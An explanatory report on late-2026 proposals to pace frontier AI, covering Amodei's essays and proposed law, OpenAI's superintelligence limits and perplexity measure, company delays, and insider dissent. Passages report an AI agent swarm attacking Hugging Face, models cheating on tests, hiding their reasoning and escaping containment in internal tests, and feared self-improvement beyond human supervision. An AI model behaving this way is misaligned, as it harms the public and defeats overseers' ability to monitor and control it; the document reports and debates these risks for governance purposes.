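Amodei made his first proposal on 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. One was that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next ones. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

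His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

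Anthropic committed to taking the first step whatever its competitors did, and Amodei called on governments to require those competitors to take it too. The second step would need government support because antitrust law may forbid some agreements between competitors. Amodei asked only for an attempt at the third step and warned that it would be hard to verify whether other countries complied.

Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work among a bank's staff. He called it the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Suppose a company promises not to use a new model for research for two weeks. An evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot tell whether the company kept its promise, but one with an employee's access could look at what the model had been doing. This might work well for an agreement between American companies, but one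 with China would also need inspectors whom both governments trusted. METR, the Californian nonprofit that Amodei gave as an example of an evaluator, probably could not fill that role alone.

Amodei had not signed the 2023 pause letter, and in September he explained why he thought a slowdown made little sense then. He said researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of 2023, and compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought they could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about research, but the pause letter's signers also wanted audits and new regulators. Governments could have started on both in 2023, and Amodei was still asking for them in late 2026.

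### How the other chief executives replied

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman accepted the goal and the first step. Musk replied with three friendly words and committed xAI to nothing, but even that was a change for the company, which had no signers on the July letter when the letter launched.

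Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign, paraphrases Zuckerberg as telling AI companies to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. Self-policing allows a company to slow down when it sees a danger, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure that, as the July signers had complained, discourages every company from slowing down alone.

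In September, Amodei proposed that companies work out voluntary standards while legislators considered a law. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that "passing laws can take time". In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

### A law to block dangerous models

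On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Three of the principles are about inspection, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model, began to use one internally, or prepared to release one. They would also have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cybersecurity and national security dangers, and for loss of control. Every frontier company would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

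Under Amodei's proposed law, regulators who found a risk unacceptable could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it, Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The law would therefore cover models that a company never releases, which addresses the worry Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised in July.

Under the fifth principle, pacing, regulators would use the same power to keep capabilities from getting too far ahead of safeguards. They would block a company from training or deploying a model that reached a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. A qualified agency would set the levels. Amodei proposed no numbers for them, but he suggested CAISSI, a US government body that already works with Anthropic on testing, as the agency.

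For example, the agency might set a threshold for a model's ability to break into computer networks. A company whose model reached it would have to show better protection against theft and misuse before going further.

Amodei preferred these levels to a cap on computing power. This makes sense because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips, so a fixed cap would gradually allow more dangerous models. But regulators can count chips before training begins, and they can't test a model until it exists. To block a training run in advance using these levels, they would have to predict what the model could do.

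Critics doubted the inspections would achieve much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supported mandatory risk assessments but could not think of a required report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He noted that Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another for its own use. He also thought companies were giving embedded evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

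According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI, which means making it act as people intend, and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The objection is fair because the plan has no published thresholds, so the agency would have a lot of discretion over which models to stop.

Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with it. Anthropic had recently taken a milder position in private. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, describes a 37-page draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on 16 October. It differed from Amodei's outline in two main ways:

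- Only the Commerce Department could have sought to halt a model. It would have needed a federal judge's agreement and an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.
- The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would update this part.

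Amodei's essay is more recent and may reflect a change of mind. But he named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit, and a company's draft legislation is usually better evidence of what it will lobby for than its chief executive's essay. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a bill that includes the stronger powers.

### The wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He distinguished between researchers using AI to help them and an AI system building its successor with no human involvement. He thought current models could not yet build their successors on their own but might soon be able to.

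Under his proposed rule, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The company could use the model for safety work in the meantime.

The rule would limit how fast improvements can build on one another. Without it, a model that finished training on 1 March could start designing its successor that day. The successor might be a better researcher and finish its own successor sooner. With a 90-day wait, at most about four models a year could each help build the next, or about six with a 60-day wait, however fast the research became. People would have at least two or three months to study each model before it influenced another.

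During the wait, a company could still use its older models to develop new ones, so the rule would delay the most capable model's contribution to research without stopping the company's progress.

METR has found some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, so the finding supports Amodei's claim of acceleration much more than his fear that full recursive self-improvement is near. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the estimate harder for outsiders to assess.

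The effect of the wait would depend on how Congress defined "much more capable", because a company could release a series of small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. The safety exemption would also be hard to apply. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it also makes the model a more useful researcher. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge such cases, which is one reason his third and fourth principles depend on each other.

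### What Part 2 proposes between states

None of the five principles involves another government. The United States could carry out Amodei's proposals on China on its own. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists the main ones: blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and acting more firmly against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. They are meant to preserve the American lead so that American companies can be careful without falling behind.

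Diplomacy was only a minor topic. Amodei recalled his September proposal for coordination with China, and in a footnote he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

Anthropic had been more ambitious in June, when it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. Scientific American reported that Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Fortune (2026) noted that companies in several countries would have had to stop on the same terms. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

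Congress could pass the November proposal without waiting for anyone else, so it could not use the need to wait as an excuse for doing nothing, as it easily could with the June plan. But the November proposal would not bind Chinese companies.

The short American lead is a serious problem for Amodei's argument. In September he hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two for research, but in November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers would probably catch up before the year or two was over. Chip controls might widen the lead enough to prevent this. If they don't, his plan needs an agreement with China, the part he has developed least.

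Other people objected that Amodei wasn't trying to stop the most dangerous work at all. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, said that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, but his other two objections, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, still would.

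### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposed two principles for standards that AI companies would share. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and companies could raise the limits as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The second would require a company to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds.

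The second principle is close to Amodei's fifth. The first goes further in one respect than Amodei's thresholds, which would let a company continue once its safeguards had caught up. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. A model could therefore pass every available safety test and still be too intelligent to build.

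Altman seemed aware that people wouldn't expect this position from him. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, and said he loved technological acceleration but loved people more.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman's essay gives governments no specific role. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They wrote that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they proposed no vote, law or institution for deciding this.

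The same two men had been more specific about enforcement in their 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for an international inspector. The 2026 essay does not call for one, but it adds a way to measure capability and sets the first threshold at a level that companies would reach on their current course.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control by building it. They want every frontier company to make this commitment. It is a very large commitment if taken seriously, but each company would judge for itself whether it was about to lose control, and a company confident in its own methods could make the promise without expecting to change anything.

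### Perplexity as a yardstick

Limiting intelligence requires a way to measure it. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). Here are two models that each predict the same two words:

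- Model A gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, so its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4.
- Model B gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, so its perplexity is √(2 × 2) = 2.

Lower perplexity is better, so an upper limit on intelligence would be a lower limit on perplexity. Model A's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice between four equally likely words, and Model B's were as uncertain as a choice between two.

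Perplexity is a practical measure for pacing because a company can calculate it during pretraining, long before it has a finished model to test for dangerous skills. The company could stop a run that was about to cross an agreed threshold, which would partly solve the problem of predicting a model's abilities.

According to Diario TI, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

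The first weakness arises partly because models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of 1/16. A model that divides the sentence into two pieces has a perplexity of 4, while one that divides it into four has a perplexity of 2, although both predicted it equally well. Companies could fix this by scoring per character on an agreed set of texts. They would have to keep those texts out of the training data, since a model that had memorised them would appear more intelligent than it was.

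The second weakness is more serious for a safety limit. A model that reasons for an hour can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered at once, but its perplexity is the same in both cases. A company could keep making its systems more capable by improving how they reason, while staying within the agreed limit. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to measure these gains.

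Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people, which is the subject of the first principle. Language models already predict text better than people do, so setting the limit at human performance would not be useful. Somebody would still have to decide which perplexity corresponds to an AI that people can no longer understand.

OpenAI has started to publish its perplexity figures despite their value to competitors. The figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them yet. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI. His own proposal also needs a common measure, because the agency in his fifth principle would have to set thresholds in terms that apply to every company.

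Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. For example, before training a more capable model, a company might have to show that its staff could still detect when a model was hiding its intentions. They said models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

### What the companies did to themselves

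Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident had caused the decision. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

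Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a note in which Amodei said that smaller-scale work was continuing during the delay and would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Anthropic also continued to sell its existing models. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of the wait Amodei proposed. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research on making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Amodei presented this as an experiment and admitted that it was much less than he wanted the law to require.

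Other changes probably took more staff time. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also delayed the general release of some newer models until it became better at detecting misuse.

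Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when the pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in a prospectus filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. The delay was probably real, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its length and purpose.

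OpenAI's main pause came earlier, in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". The pause was broader than Anthropic's delay of one model. Altman and Brockman did not say how long it lasted. Nakanune.ru's *OpenAI призвала ограничить развитие "сверхразумного" ИИ* (2026) links the pause to difficulty in monitoring powerful models. It adds that OpenAI restricted its experimental systems' internet access and built a "Control Room" to shut models down in an emergency.

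Both companies therefore slowed part of their work without waiting for competitors. Companies can evidently delay for weeks despite competitive pressure, but these cases are poor evidence that any company would slow down alone for the year or two that Amodei wanted. OpenAI used its pause to argue for shared standards, since it did not know whether other companies were being as careful.

### Hassabis's standards body and the global pact

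In July, Demis Hassabis had proposed a standards body for frontier AI within the US government. Tech Trenches disliked both his plan and Amodei's, but thought Amodei's was better in some respects. Under Amodei's plan, a government agency or licensed third party would do the testing, and states could pass stricter laws.

A US body could set rules for Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company, but it would have no authority over Chinese developers. Hassabis has also supported a global pact on AI proposed by the British politician Andy Burnham. A pact between governments could cover companies outside the US body's authority. Whether it would be a binding international limit would depend on what it prohibited and who checked compliance.

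### The proposals against the four questions

Amodei is the only one of these executives whose own essays propose both coordination between states and legally binding limits, but he proposes them separately. His plan for China would not be legally binding, and the law he proposes would apply only in the United States.

| Proposal | What to limit | Binding in law? | International? | Now or on a condition? |
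|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | How fast companies improve their models, with no figure | Not at first, though he wants governments to require embedded evaluators | Yes, as an attempt at coordination | Evaluators now; the rest once companies and governments agree |
| Amodei, November | Training, use or release of models that pose unacceptable risks; use of new models to build the next | Yes, with regulators able to block a model | No, United States only | Once Congress acts; blocking depends on risk or capability, and the wait applies to each much more capable model |
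| Altman and Brockman for OpenAI, November | How far superintelligence exceeds people; progress past capability thresholds | No, shared standards with no enforcer | Left open, though meant for every frontier company | At thresholds that nobody has set |
| Hassabis, July | Whatever the body's standards cover | Possibly, since the body would be within the US government | No, United States only | Once the government creates the body |

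## Resignations and dissent inside the companies in autumn 2026

Six days before Dario Amodei rejected a pause in his November essay, Axios reported that some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to stop training new models. Those insiders were anonymous, but others had openly disagreed with their executives that autumn. The best known was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that AI could kill everyone.

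### What Coxon said

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and in July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Six weeks later he announced his resignation in a thread on X that drew more than 100 million views.

A former Anthropic researcher wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly," in a thread that IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes at length. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build superintelligence first. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, but he feared a system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it. He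 thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing, though Axios called him a whistleblower. He told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected that it eventually would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". According to InfoCom, he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere. He had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

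Coxon asked for more than Amodei did. He hoped rival companies would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing an international race might eventually take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning*. By November he was saying that Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement at all, whereas Amodei's proposed law would only slow it down.

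A ban on improving capabilities would be very strict, but Coxon did not say which governments should impose it, how they would enforce it or when it would end, so it fell short of a proposal for a binding international limit.

### Which shares he gave up

Some reports say that Coxon gave up his equity and others that he kept it. Both are right, because he had been paid in shares by two companies:

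- **Anthropic.** Employees had to stay for six months before any of their stock vested. Coxon left after four, so he gave up all of it.
- **OpenAI.** He kept the equity from his previous job. At a Stanford event on 9 November he called it "blood money" but explained that he liked money. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to donate its whole value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

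He told Mills that none of his shares had vested when he left Anthropic, although the Standard's report that he left before they had "fully vested" could suggest that he kept some. If he had stayed another two months, he would have received his first shares shortly before 19 November, when Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market valued at $1.3 trillion.

The shares he gave up are better evidence of his sincerity than the shares he promised to donate. He lost the Anthropic stock when he left, before he could have known how much attention he would get. He has not yet made the donation or named the organisations that would receive it. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he has not disclosed how much OpenAI stock he holds.

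His OpenAI stake doesn't seem to have motivated the warning. He criticized OpenAI as harshly as Anthropic, and the slowdown he wanted would probably have lowered the value of his shares.

### How Anthropic and its staff replied

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Two Anthropic employees publicly replied to Coxon in support.

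Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, called the thread well worth reading. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) shows that he first said he was writing in a personal capacity.

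Hubinger did not agree with everything Coxon had said. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", while Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036. Hubinger also did not repeat Coxon's main accusation, that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. The two could not speak for everyone who builds AI, and Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, had been much less worried in his comment on the July letter.

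Still, people in charge of a safety problem very rarely tell the public that their company has no plan to solve it. Amodei says in his essays that companies need more time for safety research, but he presents Anthropic as able to use that time well. Hubinger was less reassuring than his chief executive, although he did not ask governments to do anything Amodei opposed.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned. He gave reasons other than the resignation for writing it, though Coxon may have affected its timing. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) presents the two events in sequence, which could suggest that Coxon prompted the essay.

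### Testimony to the New York City Council

On 5 October Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing on the risks of AI. Alex Turner, who had resigned from Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified remotely. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by June 2024, when he signed *A Right to Warn*, although KSAT describes the witnesses as recently departed employees.

Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. The council was considering a "kill switch" for AI systems that went out of control. Coxon thought a kill switch might help in the short term but that the most advanced developers would also have to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Kokotajlo also asked for a slowdown, and for more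 transparency.

Turner addressed the common argument that the United States cannot slow down because of China. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked how to balance slowing down against competing with China, he answered that American companies might well be building their own adversary, AI that did not share human goals and could one day be more powerful than China. This is a good reply to anyone who treats losing the race as the only danger, but it doesn't explain how to stop China from building the same adversary, which would take an agreement between the two countries.

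Four current employees also testified, but as representatives of their companies. Logan Graham of Anthropic, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta all spoke under oath. Meta had agreed to take part in September. The other three companies agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, Menin said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build’* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, sent nobody even after the council subpoenaed it.

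When Menin asked the four to estimate the risk of the worst catastrophe, none gave a number. Dwyer said it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". She added that companies should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", but her condition for training models was a clear standard. If Congress made it law, it would be stricter than anything OpenAI's chief executive proposed in November.

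The critics were also former employees at an earlier hearing, in September 2024, when a US Senate subcommittee heard from William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). No current employee of a frontier AI company testified against the company's position at either hearing. Legislators who want to question an insider with up-to-date knowledge have mostly had to rely on people the companies chose to send.

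### The Axios report of 24 November

In a second scoop for Axios, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Their general worry is that models are learning to cheat on tests and hide their reasoning faster than researchers are learning to catch them.

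The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, but others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models inside the companies. A company might then sell products for science or mathematics that used its best model without giving customers the model itself.

Keeping a model internal would protect the public from customers who misuse it, but not from the model itself. Researchers warned that internal testing and use carry risks too, according to Business Today. The July attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence for this, since unreleased models carried it out. On this point, the people who wanted training to stop had the better argument. The case against stopping is that researchers learn to control powerful models partly by studying them, and that one company's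 halt would not stop its competitors.

Both companies gave Mills a statement:

- **OpenAI** said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.
- **Anthropic** agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said its responsibility began in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself, and pointed to its recent delay in pretraining.

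Neither statement denied that staff were worried or said whether the company would consider stopping training. Several employees had also told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared the executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article contains no response from executives to the accusation about profit.

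Mills's report has serious limits as evidence. The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how senior they are or whether they work with the models. Some were outside the two companies. Mills does not give a number for "many" employees, and two dozen people would be about 0.15 per cent of the roughly 16,000 staff that LinkedIn showed for Anthropic and OpenAI in July. Alarmed people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

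The article also contains no published measurements. It reports that some models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, but doesn't describe the tests or say how often the models got out. Its headline calls the models too powerful "to ever release", though some of its sources thought the problem was fixable.

The companies were also still releasing new models. Anthropic had done so earlier in November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by the 19th, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. This is compatible with Mills's report, since her sources were talking about stronger models the companies were holding back.

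The central worry is probably justified. Other evidence supports it, including Hubinger's reply to Coxon, and Altman and Brockman have admitted that OpenAI's models had become harder to monitor. But it is unknown how many employees want to stop training because of this worry.

If Mills's sources are right about OpenAI, the company may not be meeting the standard that Dwyer gave the New York council seven weeks earlier. OpenAI would have difficulty making an extremely strong case that it can control a model its staff cannot reliably contain in a test.

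### Signing a statement and staying

An employee with these worries can sign a public statement and keep working, speak to a reporter anonymously, or resign. Signing requires the least sacrifice, especially when the employer agrees with the statement. Coxon signed one in July.

Hubinger and Marks took a larger risk, because they supported a man who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives. They don't seem to have lost their jobs over it. Axios still described Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. By staying, he kept his access to unreleased models and his influence over the research he considers most important.

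Press coverage of Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and the New York witnesses reports no retaliation against any of them in 2026. This is mildly encouraging after OpenAI's exit agreements, but it doesn't show that speaking out is safe. If Anthropic dismissed Hubinger, newspapers would probably report it. They would be much less likely to hear that a junior engineer had missed a promotion, or that a press office had stopped approving someone's interviews, the kind of penalty Neel Nanda described in 2025.

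Managers can listen politely to an employee who stays and then carry on regardless, as Turner found at Google DeepMind before he resigned. The employee also continues to contribute to the company's work, which matters more for someone like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable, than for Hubinger, whose job is to make them safer.

### Speaking anonymously

Mills's sources revealed that some people inside the companies wanted to stop training, which no open letter had revealed. They also got both companies to comment on it. If they had waited for a statement their executives would sign, they would probably have had to accept much milder wording.

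Employees who talk to journalists anonymously risk losing their jobs if their employers identify them. They could also be sued if they revealed confidential information, since California's whistleblower law does not cover disclosures to the press. As long as they remain anonymous, they keep their salaries, shares and access to the models.

Employees who stay anonymous lose the ability to answer questions publicly. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees, which cannot happen while their identities are secret. In October a legislator could ask Coxon what he had seen and what he wanted, and judge his answers, but nobody outside Axios can question Mills's sources. A company can therefore reply to them in general terms with little risk of being contradicted.

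### Resigning

Resigning costs employees more than other forms of dissent. Coxon gave up his salary and all his Anthropic stock. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already received their shares, so leaving probably cost them less.

In return, Coxon could say what he liked, and people paid attention. Hundreds of engineers had signed the July letter, but it was Coxon whom a city council invited to testify. Days after Coxon resigned, Altman said OpenAI should not go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credits Coxon's thread in its headline with postponing a trillion-dollar stock market listing, though the article says OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic went ahead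 with its own listing ten weeks after Coxon left.

Few resignations get as much attention as Coxon's did. His stood out partly because he left the company with the best reputation for safety, just before his shares vested and a few weeks after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to InfoCom, a safety researcher had left Anthropic earlier in 2026, warning that the world was in danger, and went on to write poetry. Future resignations will probably have less effect as the public gets used to them.

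His fame also led people to look more closely at his finances. At Stanford, the political scientist Robert Reich pressed him on whether keeping his OpenAI shares undermined his credibility, and his answer was ridiculed more than anything he had said about AI. Anonymous sources and employees who sign alongside a thousand others don't have to face that question.

Coxon is not sure he was right to leave. He told the Stanford audience that he might have had more impact by staying at Anthropic and doing safety research, and that he might go back to an AI company. Ten days later he told AFP that too little time was left for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies down. If he is right, leaving made sense for him, because he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had little influence to give up, much less than Hubinger would.

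Kokotajlo left OpenAI more than two years ago, before any of the models that worried Mills's sources existed, so his inside knowledge is out of date. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, and legislators still ask for his advice.

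## Why people who build AI ask for limits on it

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, but most of the others who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to have kept building the systems they wanted governments to be able to slow. Only a few dozen signers wrote comments beside their names explaining why they want limits. These comments are the fullest account insiders have given of their reasons, though they probably leave out some motives, such as money, because they were written under an employer's name.

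### The reasons signers gave

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people time to make AI go well, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Signers at rival companies made the same point in the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, felt that competition pushed every lab to do as little work as possible on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders thought things could go terribly wrong.

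Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unimpressed. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web. Sinofsky is right that a company can stop, and Gao didn't deny it. Gao wrote only that nobody was willing to. It is less clear what a company would achieve by stopping alone.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, used his comment on the July letter only to refer readers to his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The essay describes two ways a company can slow down alone. A company that is ahead can "burn" its lead. If it is six months ahead, it can spend six months on safety and still be level with its nearest competitor. Or it can drop out of the race and let the others pass. It could then put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use, but the companies still racing would be as dangerous as before.

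The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so a company that gives up its lead to slow down gains little time. Gao's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what slowing down achieves. A company can slow down alone, but this won't make the world much safer unless its competitors slow down too.

Other signers were mainly concerned with being prepared. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought it would be "negligent" to have no plan for slowing AI if that became necessary. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that a coordinated change of pace "will be hard and needs prep", in a post reproduced by thezvi. If governments need two years to agree on how to inspect each other's data centres, and clear evidence of danger arrives six months before the danger itself, governments that wait for the evidence before they start will finish eighteen months too late.

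This argument can persuade people who are sceptical of pacing. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expected it to be extremely difficult and thought a careless attempt could do more harm than good. He signed because he wanted anyone who attempted it to have researched and planned it first. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a pause would leave control of AI in a few hands. He thought a mechanism invented in a crisis would be bad, so people who shared his worry should start work early.

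The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence both asked for an immediate stop, so they did not rely on this reasoning. By September 2026, at least one prominent signer of the July letter, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, thought there was little time left to prepare. He wrote, in much firmer terms than the letter, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

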